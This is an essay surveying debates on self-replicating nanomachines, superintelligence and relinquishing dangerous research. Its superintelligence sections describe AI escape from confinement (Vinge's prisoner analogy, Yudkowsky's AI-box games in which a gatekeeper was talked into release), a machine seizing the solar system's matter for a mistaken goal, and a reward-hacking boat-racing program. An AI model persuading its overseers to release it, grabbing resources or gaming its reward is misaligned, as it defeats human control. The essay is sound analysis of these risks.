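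Another rule in the guidelines is meant to keep machines from evolving. Bacteria evolve because a copying error sometimes produces a variant that works better. Developers would encrypt a machine's instructions so that any error scrambles the whole blueprint. A faulty copy would then be useless, so natural selection could not favor it.

The guidelines were voluntary and modelled on the safety guidelines for gene splicing. Privately funded researchers had followed those although they did not have to. The group endorsed no treaty, arguing that a ban obeyed by 99.99% of developers would leave the technology to the 0.01% who ignored it. The same reasoning counts against the guidelines, which also bind only those willing to follow them. They offered good protection against careless developers but hardly any against hostile ones. They were also written for machines that did not exist, so nobody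 could test whether a proposed safeguard worked, whereas biologists were already splicing genes when they drew up their own rules.

### Fat fingers and sticky fingers

These precautions would be unnecessary if assemblers were impossible. The best-known person to say they were impossible was Richard Smalley, a Rice University chemist who had won a Nobel Prize in 1996 for discovering fullerenes, a family of carbon molecules. He answered "never" to the question of how soon we would see Drexler's robots in "Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots", published in *Scientific American* in September 2001.

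Smalley gave two reasons for thinking that a machine could not place individual atoms precisely. It would have to control the surrounding atoms as well, which would take several "fingers", and since the fingers are also made of atoms, they would be too fat to fit into so small a space. They would also be sticky, because the atom would bond to the finger and might not come off.

Drexler replied in an open letter. *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes it with three further letters between the two men. Drexler complained that Smalley had attacked a straw man. The assemblers Drexler proposed would hold and position whole reactive molecules. The atoms in these molecules stay bonded to their neighbours, so the assemblers would need no fingers to control them. Enzymes and ribosomes (the structures that build proteins in a cell) do precise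 chemistry without such fingers.

Smalley took up the comparison with enzymes. He argued that an assembler that worked like an enzyme would need water, so it could not make anything that is unstable in water. He added that living things cannot make steel, copper or a crystal of silicon, and asked how such a machine could then build a laser or a radio. If the assembler worked without water, he argued, it would need a kind of chemistry that had "eluded us for centuries", and he asked Drexler to describe it.

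Drexler answered that his machines would contain no enzymes or living cells. They would be tiny factories in which computer-controlled conveyors and mechanical arms would bring molecules together in the right position and keep them away from anything else they might react with. He claimed that, for well-chosen molecules, this could work about a million times a second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. Smalley replied that you cannot make two molecules react as you wish by pushing them together, any more than you can make two people fall in love that way. The molecules would usually react, he said, but in the wrong way. He thought the reactions a mechanical arm could perform reliably would make "a very, very short list".

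The real disagreement, which came rather late in the exchange, was over whether a machine could carry out a long list of reactions with the extraordinary reliability Drexler needed. Even a small error rate would ruin the proposal. If a replicator has a billion atoms and the arm misplaces one in a million, each copy contains about a thousand mistakes, and that damaged copy then builds the next generation. Drexler had calculations and computer simulations to support him, but no experiment in which a machine had carried out a long series of such steps.

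Smalley's argument about water was his weakest. Some enzymes work in organic solvents, and industry makes silicon crystals and steel without any enzymes. In a letter reprinted in Foresight Institute's *Drexler challenges opponents of nanotechnology* (2004), Drexler wrote that he had yet to find a scientist willing to endorse the claim that controlled chemical synthesis requires water. But refuting that claim did not show that assemblers would work. Living cells prove that molecular machines can build copies of themselves, but they are poor evidence that stiff, dry machinery could do the same, because their parts are soft and flexible and make use of the constant jostling of the water around them.

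Each man also had a stake in the outcome. Smalley was a leading supporter of the US government's nanoscale research programme and feared that frightening stories would reduce public support for it. Drexler wanted the same programme to fund molecular manufacturing, and said that failing to develop it in a competitive world would amount to unilateral disarmament. He repeatedly asked for an independent scientific review.

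In 2006, a National Research Council committee examined molecular manufacturing in *A Matter of Size*. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict how fast, accurate or efficient the process might become, and that experiments would have to settle the matter. This is still the fairest verdict on the debate, because Smalley had found serious difficulties without proving that assemblers break any law of physics, and Drexler had not shown that anyone could build one.

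### From gray goo to nanoparticles

By then Drexler no longer saw gray goo as the main worry. In June 2004 the Foresight Institute announced *Safe Exponential Manufacturing*, a paper he had written with Chris Phoenix of the Center for Responsible Nanotechnology (*Nanotechnology Pioneer Calms Fears of Runaway Replicators*, 2004). According to a press report, *Nanotechnology pioneer slays 'grey goo' myths* (2004), the paper's main point is that large-scale molecular manufacturing does not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves.

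A desktop factory of the kind Drexler had described to Smalley could build the parts of a second factory, and those two could build two more. The number of factories still doubles, so the economic argument still holds. But each factory stays where it is and stops when somebody cuts off its power or its supply of chemicals. According to a later version of the Foresight Institute's guidelines, a single machine taken out of such a system would be as inert as a light bulb pulled from its socket. Making a machine that could operate in the wild would take extra work, with no commercial reason to do it.

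Phoenix and Drexler still held that runaway replicators were physically possible, but they had removed the most likely route to an accident. In Times Higher Education's *You have been 'grey gooed'*, Drexler called the scenario "an obsolete distraction" from other serious concerns and complained that newspapers had confused the two. One had quoted him as saying both that there was nothing to fear from nanotechnology and that its use to make powerful weapons was a far more serious danger. The factories made such weapons no less alarming, because a government whose factories double in number can also arm itself very quickly.

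In July 2004 the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering published *Nanoscience and nanotechnologies*, a report the British government had commissioned the year before. Their working group had seen no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that self-replicating nanoscale machines were possible, and no interest among mainstream scientists in developing them. It was much more concerned about manufactured nanoparticles and carbon nanotubes. Very small particles have a large surface area for their weight, so they may react more strongly than the same substance in bulk, and some may enter cells. The working group recommended that laboratories and factories treat these materials as hazardous, and that companies avoid releasing them into the environment as far as possible until more was known.

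This advice was sensible, but it concerned nanoparticles rather than self-replicating machines. Nanoparticles were already on sale, and toxicologists could expose animals or cells to them and measure the harm. The worst outcome was something like another asbestos, which would be dreadful but would not end human history. Regulators could study this risk by ordinary methods, and "nanotechnology risk" came to mean the risk from nanoparticles. The literature contained no evidence for replicators, but this did not show that they were impossible, and little evidence could be expected when hardly anyone had received money to try to build them.

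### Molecular machines in 2026

As of 2026, no one has built an assembler of the kind Drexler described, let alone one that copies itself. In *Radical Abundance*, Drexler (2013) still expected what he now called "atomically precise manufacturing" to transform the economy soon. He had given up the word "nanotechnology" by then, according to a review on the website Fourmilab.

Chemists have made progress with smaller things. The 2016 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Jean-Pierre Sauvage, Fraser Stoddart and Ben Feringa for designing molecular machines, such as rings that slide along a thread and rotors that turn when light strikes them. In 2013 David Leigh's group in Manchester made a machine in which a ring travels along a molecular thread, picks up amino acids and joins them in order. The machine took many hours to add each amino acid, whereas a ribosome adds several per second. Protein design,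 one of the routes that Drexler recommended to Smalley, has advanced further, and its pioneer David Baker shared the 2024 chemistry prize.

These results slightly support Drexler, because they show that people can design molecules that perform mechanical tasks. They are much weaker evidence that a replicator is possible, because neither Leigh's machine nor the designed proteins can build the machinery that made them. Leigh's machine makes one short product from parts that chemists have already threaded in place, and designed proteins mostly work in water, as Smalley would have expected.

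Molecular nanotechnology had stood near the top of the futurists' rankings. It fell partly because Drexler, its best-known advocate, withdrew the most vivid scenario, and the one that remained, an arms race between factories, required a technology that showed no sign of arriving. Forty years without an assembler are a good reason to doubt forecasts that put one only a decade or two away, though they do not show that one is impossible, since few people have seriously tried to build it. Meanwhile, biologists were recreating viruses and computer scientists were building more capable AI systems, so researchers who worried about those technologies had new results to study every year. Drexler also turned to artificial intelligence and published a long report on it at Oxford in 2019.

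An experiment could revive concern about self-replicating machines. A machine that performed thousands of different mechanical reactions in a row, with almost no errors, would overcome Smalley's strongest objection. If it could also make most of its own parts, Drexler's calculation of how fast such machines multiply and Freitas's estimate of how much heat they give off would matter again.

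## Artificial superintelligence as a threat

In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that, unlike Drexler's self-copying replicators, could design another machine more intelligent than itself. The second machine could do the same, and Good thought that such machines would soon leave human intelligence far behind. In 2002 Bostrom ranked a badly programmed superintelligence as the fourth most likely cause of sudden extinction, one place above an engineered pathogen.

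### From Good's machine to the Singularity

Good had broken German codes with Alan Turing during the Second World War. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, quotes Turing as writing in 1951 that thinking machines would soon outstrip our "feeble powers" and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. Good proposed a mechanism in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any human being. Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion".

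That last step does not follow from the definition alone. A machine that is better than people at designing machines can presumably improve on their work, but the definition does not specify by how much or how quickly. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first machine takes two years to design its successor and that each new machine works twice as fast as the one before. The next designs take one year, six months, three months and so on, and the whole infinite series fits within four years. But improvements may get harder to find. If each one takes twice as much work as the last, every generation takes two years and there is no explosion. If each takes three times as much work, the generations take two, three, then four and a half years, and progress slows down.

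In an earlier essay, Good (1962) argued that the steps would be small. He supposed that engineers had built a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. For many times the money, they could probably build one that matched a human baby, and for slightly more, one that matched the baby Newton. They could then educate the machine, teach it how it was made and ask it to design a larger and cheaper one. This makes it plausible that engineers would not stop at a machine as clever as an ordinary person, though Good had no way to measure the costs.

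Good began the 1965 paper by claiming that human survival depended on building an ultraintelligent machine early. He also called it the last invention people would ever need to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control. Barrat complains in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that writers who quote the passage usually leave out the proviso. Barrat also found biographical notes from 1998 in which Good, then in his eighties, suspected that "survival" should be replaced by "extinction", because international competition would make it impossible to stop the machines from taking over. Probably only Good's assistant knew of the notes at the time, so they can hardly have influenced the younger futurists who were reaching the same conclusion.

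Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its popular name, "the Singularity". *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), a talk for a NASA-sponsored symposium, used the term for the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence, after which our existing models of the world would no longer apply. Vinge expected it to come quickly, by analogy with evolution. Animals mostly adapt at the speed of natural selection, but people can try out possibilities in their heads and so solve many problems thousands of times faster. He thought superhuman minds would bring a further speedup of the same kind.

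Drexler had suggested that engineers could confine a superhuman machine, or bind it with rules, and examine its results before using them. Vinge thought confinement was hopeless. He compared the machine to a person locked in a house by captors who think a million times more slowly. During one of the captors' days, the prisoner would have the equivalent of more than 2,700 years to think of "helpful advice" that happened to lead to an escape. He also argued that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less capable than its unrestricted rivals, so competition would favour the more dangerous machines.

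The prisoner in this example is only a human who thinks faster, which Vinge called "weak superhumanity". He doubted that speed alone could produce strong superhumanity, since a dog's mind might run at high speed for a thousand years without having any human insight.

### How Bostrom reached his date

Vinge said he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, basing this largely on the trend in computer hardware. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a detailed forecast of this kind by estimating how many operations per second the human brain performs and then how long supercomputers would take to match it.

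His upper estimate assumes that every neuron matters. The brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 5,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Each synapse carries about 100 signals a second, and each signal contains perhaps five bits of information:

10¹¹ × 5,000 × 100 × 5 = 2.5 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.

Bostrom rounded this to 10¹⁷. He thought the true figure might be much lower, because large groups of neurons often fire together and so duplicate each other's work.

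He based the lower estimate on robotics. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) started from the retina, the layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye. The retina detects edges and movements at about a million points, ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for each detection, so a computer would need a billion instructions a second to do the retina's work. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ operations a second for the whole brain.

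The estimate depends heavily on whether one scales from the retina to the brain by volume or by number of neurons. Moravec scaled by volume, but by his own figures the brain has only 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina, and scaling by neurons gives 10¹² operations a second. (Bostrom describes the calculation as if Moravec had scaled by neurons, but reports the result for volume.) The fastest supercomputer at the end of 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. By the neuron-based estimate, it already had the processing power of a human brain, yet it showed nothing like human intelligence. Either that estimate is wrong or processing power is much less than half the problem of building a human-level AI.

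Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had chess chips that did the equivalent of about 3 × 10¹² operations a second, a thirtieth of that estimate. He found it plausible that Kasparov could apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. Nobody had measured that fraction, so the check shows only that the estimate is not absurd.

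The dates follow from Moore's law. Starting from the 1997 supercomputer, the calculation gives the following results.

| Brain's capacity (operations a second) | Doublings needed | If speed doubles every 12 months | If speed doubles every 18 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁴ | about 6 | 2004 | 2007 |
| 2.5 × 10¹⁷ | about 17 | 2015 | 2024 |

Bostrom gave the same years, except for 2008 instead of 2007. He allowed up to ten more years for AI researchers to get access to such machines, because a computer costing tens of millions of dollars would first be used for other work. That puts the latest date at about 2034. This date assumes that Moore's law holds for 26 years, although he trusted it for only about 15.

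The forecast was weaker on software than on hardware. Researchers had spent more than a decade typing facts and rules into a program called CYC, and Bostrom did not expect that approach to win over sceptics. He preferred to copy the brain by building a network of artificial neurons, connecting it to cameras and microphones, and letting it learn as a child does. Engineers would need to know the brain's structure at birth and its learning rules, of which there might be only two or three.

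This plan would fail if human intelligence depended on a vast amount of genetically specified wiring. Bostrom cited experiments that suggested otherwise. When researchers redirected visual signals to the auditory cortex of newborn ferrets, that region became sensitive to visual features. People who have been blind from an early age can use their visual cortex to read Braille. These results are good evidence that much of the cortex can learn more than one function, though they don't show how it learns. Bostrom estimated that neuroscientists would know enough within about fifteen years, by 2012, but he called this "a wild guess".

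The forecast therefore combined a measured trend with a guess. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had meant to present only the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he thought it probably would not arrive by then.

### The argument for danger by 2002

In only a few sentences in 2002, Bostrom argued that superintelligence was something to fear, not merely to expect. His argument has four premises: machines can come to exceed us in practically every field, a machine with a large enough lead can overpower us, greater intelligence does not by itself bring benevolent goals, and the people who build the machine may give it the wrong goal by mistake. If all four hold, one mistake could kill everyone.

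Bostrom argued that machines could exceed human intelligence. Even an AI that learned nothing new would think faster with each improvement in hardware. One AI could also copy a skill from another without repeating the training, whereas every human surgeon has to learn surgery from the beginning. Commercial and military competition would give people strong reasons to keep improving such machines past the human level. These points are persuasive, provided that somebody can build a machine with human-level intelligence.

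The premise about power is less secure. Vinge observed that an ultraintelligent machine would be no more our tool than we are the tools of rabbits or chimpanzees. But people dominate chimpanzees with weapons, cities and farms that many generations built up, and a clever person alone in a forest would not rule the chimpanzees there. Bostrom stated the premise about power as an assumption, and supposed elsewhere in the paper that a superhuman mind could rapidly invent new technologies or perfect designs for nanotechnology. Those designs would still have to be manufactured. By his own account, producing a new chip took about 400 engineers, and a modern chip factory could cost over two billion dollars. A machine that designed a chip quickly would still have to wait for the factory or persuade people to build it.

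The premise about power also depends on rapid improvement, something like Good's intelligence explosion. Bostrom described a computer copy of a human mind that improves itself so suddenly that it becomes superhuman while everyone else remains at roughly the human level. If several rival machines improved gradually over decades, perhaps none would ever get far enough ahead.

### Why goals do not take care of themselves

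Eliezer Yudkowsky did the most to develop the premise about goals, though he had once been eager for the Singularity to come soon. Timelines' *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute* lists his essay "Staring into the Singularity" from 1996, when he was 17, and "The Plan to Singularity" from January 2000. Between 2000 and 2003 he came to believe that a superintelligence would not necessarily follow human morality. Building one as fast as possible would be the best plan if great intelligence brought goodness with it, but is dangerous if it does not.

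Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence with Brian and Sabine Atkins in 2000. Beard and Torres date the founding to 2005, but this cannot be right because the institute published a near-book-length work by him in June 2001. The later date may come from the institute's move to California, which Timelines places in February 2005.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) used "Friendly AI" to mean producing actions that benefit people without harming them, in systems advanced enough to make real-world plans. He ruled out safety measures that work only while the machine has limited intelligence or believes something false, because a machine that kept improving would outgrow them. He also thought it prudent to assume that nobody could restrain such a machine by force.

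A programmer cannot write down the right action for every situation, so the machine has to work out what its goal requires. Yudkowsky illustrated this with an imaginary planet where two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over which side of the road to drive on. Both want fewer accidents and disagree only about which side is safer. A Friendly traffic controller would find out which side is safer and send the cars there, even if its programmers had believed the opposite. The example works because the two parties share an aim, so it offers no help where people want different things. Yudkowsky admitted that he could not think of an interesting real issue that people had argued entirely as a question of fact.

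Bostrom showed how a mistaken goal could be fatal even when nobody means any harm. In his example, a superintelligence asked to solve a mathematical problem turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator, killing the person who asked. More computing power makes the machine more likely to find the answer, and if nothing in its goals counts against using the Earth as raw material, it has no reason to stop. Bostrom described the programmers' error as turning a subgoal into a supergoal. People wanted the solution only as a means to other ends, but the machine treats it as the ultimate goal.

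The year before, Yudkowsky had discussed almost the same scenario and drawn a more hopeful conclusion. A sceptic might object to a short definition of Friendliness by imagining an AI that destroys humanity while trying to prove the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. Yudkowsky answered that the story alarms us because we already know that such an AI would be unfriendly. If engineers could build an AI that fully understood how people make that judgement, they might not need to settle for a cruder, safer design.

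But an AI could understand the judgement perfectly and not act on it, just as a swindler often knows exactly what his victims would object to. Engineers would have to make the machine care about human values as well as understand them, and the machine in Bostrom's example does not care about them.

Yudkowsky also put Vinge's doubts about confinement to a rough test. In two online conversations in 2002, he played an imprisoned AI and a volunteer played the gatekeeper, who could simply refuse to release it. Timelines records that the gatekeeper let the AI out both times. Two games with volunteers who had nothing to lose are weak evidence, and Yudkowsky kept the conversations secret, so nobody else could study how he won. The results do suggest that a gatekeeper's willpower is a poor safeguard, since a human player overcame it and a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive.

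Even a machine that did exactly as it was told could bring about what Bostrom called a "shriek", a future in which advanced beings survive but realise only a narrow part of what would have been possible and desirable. A small group that controlled the first superintelligence might use it to take over the world and permanently impose its own values. The risk therefore depended on who chose the machine's goals as well as on whether those goals were mistaken.

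### Objections from the time

AI researchers had been promising human-level machines for decades. Bostrom attributed their failures to weak hardware. Most computers used in AI research had stayed at about a million operations a second, roughly the power of an insect's nervous system. He quoted Moravec's point that computing became cheaper but researchers' budgets fell just as fast, so they went from using machines that cost $10 million in the mid-1960s to workstations that cost $10,000 in the late 1980s. This is a good explanation of why early AI failed, but it does not show that AI would succeed once the hardware improved, because the programs might have been inadequate too.

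In "One Half a Manifesto" (2000), the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that software had not improved as hardware had, and that programs often became slower and more bloated as computers became faster. Moravec had already described a possible solution, which was to have programs learn from examples. Early programs for reading printed text relied on detectors that programmers had made by hand for parts of letters. Once computers passed about 100 million instructions a second, programs could learn unusual typefaces from examples. At Carnegie Mellon University, where Moravec worked, a speech-recognition program learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Lanier's complaint applies much better to programs that people write line by line than to programs that learn. But nobody chooses each rule in a program that learns, and it is harder to check what goals the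 program has acquired.

Others doubted that a computer could have a mind. The philosopher John Searle had long used the example of a man in a room who knows no Chinese but follows a rulebook to answer questions in Chinese. His answers make sense to people outside the room, but he understands none of them. In a 1999 review of a book by Kurzweil, Searle applied the same reasoning to Deep Blue. He argued that it did not know it was playing chess, and that more computing power would not bring such a machine any closer to consciousness.

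Even if Searle is right about machine consciousness, Kasparov still lost to a chess computer. Muehlhauser and Salamon (2012) later generalized the point, also using chess programs as their example: a machine need not be conscious to reshape the world according to its preferences. This answers an objection about consciousness, but it is a weaker answer to the physicist Roger Penrose, who argued that human mathematicians can grasp truths that no computer program could establish. If Penrose is right, there are limits on what machines can do as well as on what they experience.

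The hardware estimates could also have been far too low. Vinge reported that most participants at a 1992 workshop thought computers would match the brain's raw power in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons do much more computing than generally believed, which might leave the computers of the time ten orders of magnitude short. If computing power doubled every 18 months, closing that gap would take 50 years. Vinge conceded that in this case hardware might stop improving before the gap closed, and the Singularity might never happen.

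Vinge's idea is also difficult to use as a warning, because if our models fail at the Singularity, it is unclear how anyone can predict that the machines will be dangerous. One contributor to *Here are 15 Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* replied that we might be like ants to such minds and still draw some simple conclusions about their behaviour. Bostrom's example requires only the simple conclusion that a machine with a difficult goal will seek resources.

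### The forecasts in 2026

Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century, and he was wrong. Vinge's forecast runs until 2030 and Bostrom's until about 2033. As of October 2026 nobody has demonstrated a superintelligence, but both forecasts could still come true.

The hardware came roughly when they expected it. In a postscript, Bostrom noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had reached 2.6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second by October 2005, well past the lower estimate for the brain. The Japanese supercomputer Fugaku passed the upper estimate in 2020. Moravec predicted that machines costing about $1,000 would reach 10¹⁴ in the 2020s, and graphics cards at around that price now do, at least at low precision. These forecasts are impressive, given that many engineers at the time expected progress in chips to end soon. But hardware is a poor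 guide to when superintelligence will arrive, since none has appeared in the more than twenty years since a computer reached the lower estimate.

Bostrom was right that powerful AI would learn instead of relying on hand-written rules, but he misjudged how it would learn. He thought that backpropagation, a method that adjusts each connection in a network according to its share in an error, worked for a few thousand neurons and scaled badly. Developers now use it to train language models with many billions of adjustable connections. Most of these models' early training comes from text, without the childlike body and adult teachers he had in mind. Nobody had to decipher the brain's wiring first, so his timetable for neuroscience mattered much less than he supposed.

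These developments bear mainly on the premise that machines can exceed us. AI systems now outperform most people at many kinds of intellectual work, so it is much harder to argue that computers can only ever do narrow tasks. AI companies also use their models to help write the software for the next ones, a small version of Good's loop in which people still direct the research. An intelligence explosion would require each generation to speed up work on the next by more than the added difficulty slows it down. Faster progress alone would not prove that an explosion had begun, because the companies have also spent far more on chips and researchers.

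Small cases give some support to the premise about mistaken goals. In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained a program to play a boat-racing game and rewarded it for points, assuming that a high score meant a good race. The program found a lagoon where it could circle and hit the same targets repeatedly, and it outscored human players without finishing the course. Like Bostrom's calculator, it pursued the goal it was given rather than the one its makers intended, though any damage was limited to the game.

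The premise about power remains untested because no machine has yet far surpassed people in everything at once. Deep Blue surpassed Kasparov only at chess. Researchers can test whether weaker systems deceive people or break out of confinement, but a weaker system's failure to escape may be poor evidence of what a system far more capable than the researchers would do.

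## Giving up dangerous research or steering it

In April 2000 Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, presented genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics to a wide public as a single problem. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, an article for the magazine *Wired*, Joy (2000) proposed "relinquishment", by which he meant that people should stop developing the most dangerous technologies. He was hard to dismiss as an enemy of technology because he had worked on the Berkeley version of the Unix operating system and helped create the programming language Java.

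Joy dated his alarm to the autumn of 1998, when he heard Kurzweil and Searle argue in a hotel bar about whether people would one day merge with robots. Kurzweil gave him part of the manuscript of *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, which quoted a prediction that people would come to depend so heavily on machines that they could no longer switch them off. Joy saw some merit in the passage, although its author was Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs had killed three people.

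Joy had also assumed nanotechnology was a long way off, until a physicist told him in the summer of 1999 that electronics built from single molecules was now practical. He concluded that computers could keep improving for another 30 years, and that engineers would quite likely make the breakthrough needed for assemblers within 20. The news supported the first conclusion much better than the second, because a molecular switch may make a computer faster but cannot build things as an assembler would.

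### Joy's argument

Joy's reasoning has five steps:

1. Engineered organisms, nanoscale machines and intelligent robots can all copy themselves, so a small release can grow into a disaster.
2. Using these technologies will take knowledge, without the rare materials or large plants that earlier weapons of mass destruction required.
3. Individuals and small groups will therefore be able to cause destruction on a scale that once took a state.
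4. No defence will be both achievable and safe.
5. The only realistic course is to stop developing the most dangerous technologies, by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge.

The claim about copying was already true of organisms, but nobody had built a robot or a nanoscale machine that could copy itself. Joy thought it only "a small step" from an intelligent robot to one that copies itself. That seems wrong, because a robot contains chips, motors and refined metals, and making all of these would require something like an industrial economy. Software copies itself far more easily. Joy had worked on computer networks for 25 years and thought that runaway copying of software would at worst disable a network. But he was thinking of programs without much intelligence, and a capable AI system that can run on any suitable computer could multiply without a robot factory.

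The case for giving up the research depends heavily on the claim about defences, because working defences would be an alternative. Drexler had proposed a worldwide shield of nanomachines that would hunt down dangerous replicators. Joy objected that the shield might attack the biosphere itself, as an immune system sometimes attacks the body. He then extended the objection to biotechnology and robotics in a few lines, asserting that the side effects of developing shields would be at least as dangerous as the technologies themselves. This is unconvincing for biotechnology, since a vaccine is a shield and the smallpox vaccine was far less dangerous than smallpox.

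Joy did not list the experiments he wanted to stop, so his critics could take him to mean whole fields. The Fink report later did give such a list for biology.

### The comparison with nuclear weapons

Joy took his main warning from the atomic bomb. The physicists of the Manhattan Project began work because they feared that Hitler would get the bomb first, but most of them kept working after Germany surrendered. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the laboratory at Los Alamos, argued for continuing because the new United Nations ought to know about atomic weapons. Joy thought it more likely that they continued because the project was nearly finished and had built up momentum.

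After the war Oppenheimer helped draft a proposal for states to hand over nuclear weapons work to an international agency. The United States presented a version, the Baruch Plan, to the United Nations in June 1946, but the members never adopted it. By 1955 both the United States and the Soviet Union had hydrogen bombs that an aircraft could carry. Joy concluded that the chance to prevent an arms race can pass very quickly.

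The comparison holds well for people's behaviour. Researchers are reluctant to stop just before they succeed, and rival governments distrust each other's promises. It holds less well for the technologies, as Joy acknowledged. Inspectors could detect nuclear tests, measure radioactivity and tell military from commercial work reasonably well. Companies controlled most of the newer technologies and had good commercial reasons to pursue them. Joy expected inspectors to need access to computer networks as well as laboratories, which would mean some loss of privacy and trade secrecy. He also wanted scientists to adopt a code of conduct like the Hippocratic oath and to report colleagues who broke the rules.

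Bill Joy took hope from the American decision to abandon biological weapons, which he called "a shining example of relinquishment". The United States acted without waiting for its rivals, because such weapons were hard to invent and easy to copy. But the Soviet Union secretly broke the treaty that followed. The example shows that a country can have good reason to give up a weapon even if others cheat, but it is poor evidence that a ban will stop them.

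### Can society control technology without a ban?

A few days after Joy's article, Brown and Duguid (2000), in *A Response to Bill Joy and the Doom-and-Gloom Technofuturists*, attacked his assumption that only relinquishment could control these technologies. John Seely Brown was the chief scientist of Xerox, and Paul Duguid researched education and society at Berkeley. They recalled that futurists in the 1950s had expected a small nuclear power plant in every home. Protesters, regulators, treaties and the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl had since greatly slowed the spread of nuclear power. Genetically modified crops had seemed just as unstoppable until consumers boycotted them, and the seed company Monsanto suspended its research on sterile seeds.

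Brown and Duguid accused futurists of counting "1, 2, 3 . . . a million", meaning that they treat every step after the first as trivial. Joy had cited the discovery of a peptide, a chain of 32 amino acids, that helps make copies of itself. That is a very long way from a species of robots, and society has many opportunities to intervene in between.

This is a good answer to the idea that technology follows a fixed path, but not to Joy's fear of individuals. Protesters and regulators can put pressure on an electricity company because it needs permits, customers and land, but someone who secretly grows a pathogen needs none of these. The social forces that slowed nuclear power also failed to stop the superpowers from building tens of thousands of warheads.

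Brown and Duguid's confidence about the limits of machines now looks misplaced. They thought computer science was about as far as ever from a machine with the learning abilities, linguistic competence, common sense or social skills of a five-year-old. Language models now write and converse in text far better than any five-year-old.

Thomas Malthus predicted famine, and H. G. Wells predicted that technology would crush society. Brown and Duguid thought both men had helped to prevent these outcomes by alarming people into action. If so, Joy's article could be useful even if his forecast was wrong. In a longer reply, *Don't Count Society Out*, Brown and Duguid (2001) agreed that new technologies posed a profound challenge, particularly because they might copy themselves.

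Michael Dertouzos, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, doubted that anyone could choose which technologies to give up. In remarks excerpted in Foresight Institute's *MIT's Dertouzos replies to Bill Joy*, he asked whether cars had been good or bad for society overall. He argued that if we cannot settle that for an old invention, we can hardly settle it for inventions that do not exist yet. This counts strongly against giving up a whole field such as nanotechnology, which might do great good and great harm. It has little force against a ban on making smallpox resistant to vaccines, because we can see that such work is a bad idea without forecasting a century of side effects.

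### How much to give up

Kurzweil often defended Joy against people who thought the dangers were impossible. In *Promise and Peril*, Kurzweil (2000) accepted that a routine biotechnology laboratory would soon be able to make a pathogen more destructive than an atomic bomb. He objected only to how much research Joy wanted to give up. Biotechnology had already produced human insulin and better AIDS treatments, and he asked whether we should tell cancer patients that we were cancelling all bioengineered treatments. He added that nanotechnology resulted from a trend towards smaller parts throughout industry. Many separate projects contributed to it, so there was no single programme to cancel.

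He also argued that a broad ban would drive the work underground and leave deadly expertise to terrorists and other irresponsible people. He made the same argument about nanotechnology when he testified to the House Science Committee in 2003. In *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, the Extropian Max More pointed out that governments had failed to stop the spread of nuclear weapons, even though these are terrifying and relatively easy to detect. He called worldwide relinquishment a utopian fantasy and thought that coercive enforcement would turn it into a "frightening dystopia".

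Kurzweil's argument overlooks how much secrecy slows people down, even in a group as rich as Aum Shinrikyo. But Joy could not easily raise this objection, because he had argued that knowledge alone would be enough to build a doomsday weapon. If a few people with the right knowledge can build one, there is a very strong reason for a ban but very little chance that it will work. A ban can work much better if they also need skilled colleagues, special equipment and years of practice, but then individuals are less dangerous to begin with.

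Kurzweil preferred "fine-grained" relinquishment, in which researchers give up particular designs rather than whole fields. His example was the rule in the Foresight Guidelines against machines that can copy themselves in a natural environment. His alternative also included regulators, technical defences and computer-assisted surveillance by the police, so people would lose some privacy under it.

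Kurzweil offered the computer virus as evidence that defences could keep up. Early observers had feared that viruses might destroy the networks they spread through, but he estimated the damage at much less than a tenth of one per cent of the benefit people got from computers. He expected a far more vigorous response to anything that could kill on a large scale. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because programmers usually learn to stop a virus after it has infected somebody's machine. Losing some machines while they learn is tolerable, but doctors facing a new pathogen that kills most of the people it infects may not get a second chance to stop it.

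### Changing the order

Bostrom agreed that some people will violate any ban, and argued that for some technologies even a few violations would be fatal. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 200 laboratories could build a banned technology and that each independently has a 99% chance of obeying the ban. The probability that all of them obey is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so at least one will probably violate it. One or two violations do little harm if the banned product is a chemical that damages the ozone layer, but one may be enough to destroy the biosphere if the product is a machine that copies itself in the wild.

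He therefore proposed "differential technological development", which means slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against other technologies. The aim is to get the defence before the weapon, even if both will eventually exist. Suppose that biologists are on course to discover in 2030 how to make a deadly new virus, and in 2040 a drug that stops every virus. Suppose also that the annual chance of a catastrophic attack is 2% while the method exists without the drug, and zero once the drug is available.

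| Method for making the virus | Protective drug | Years without protection | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 2040 | 10 | about 18% |
| 2030 | 2036 | 6 | about 11% |
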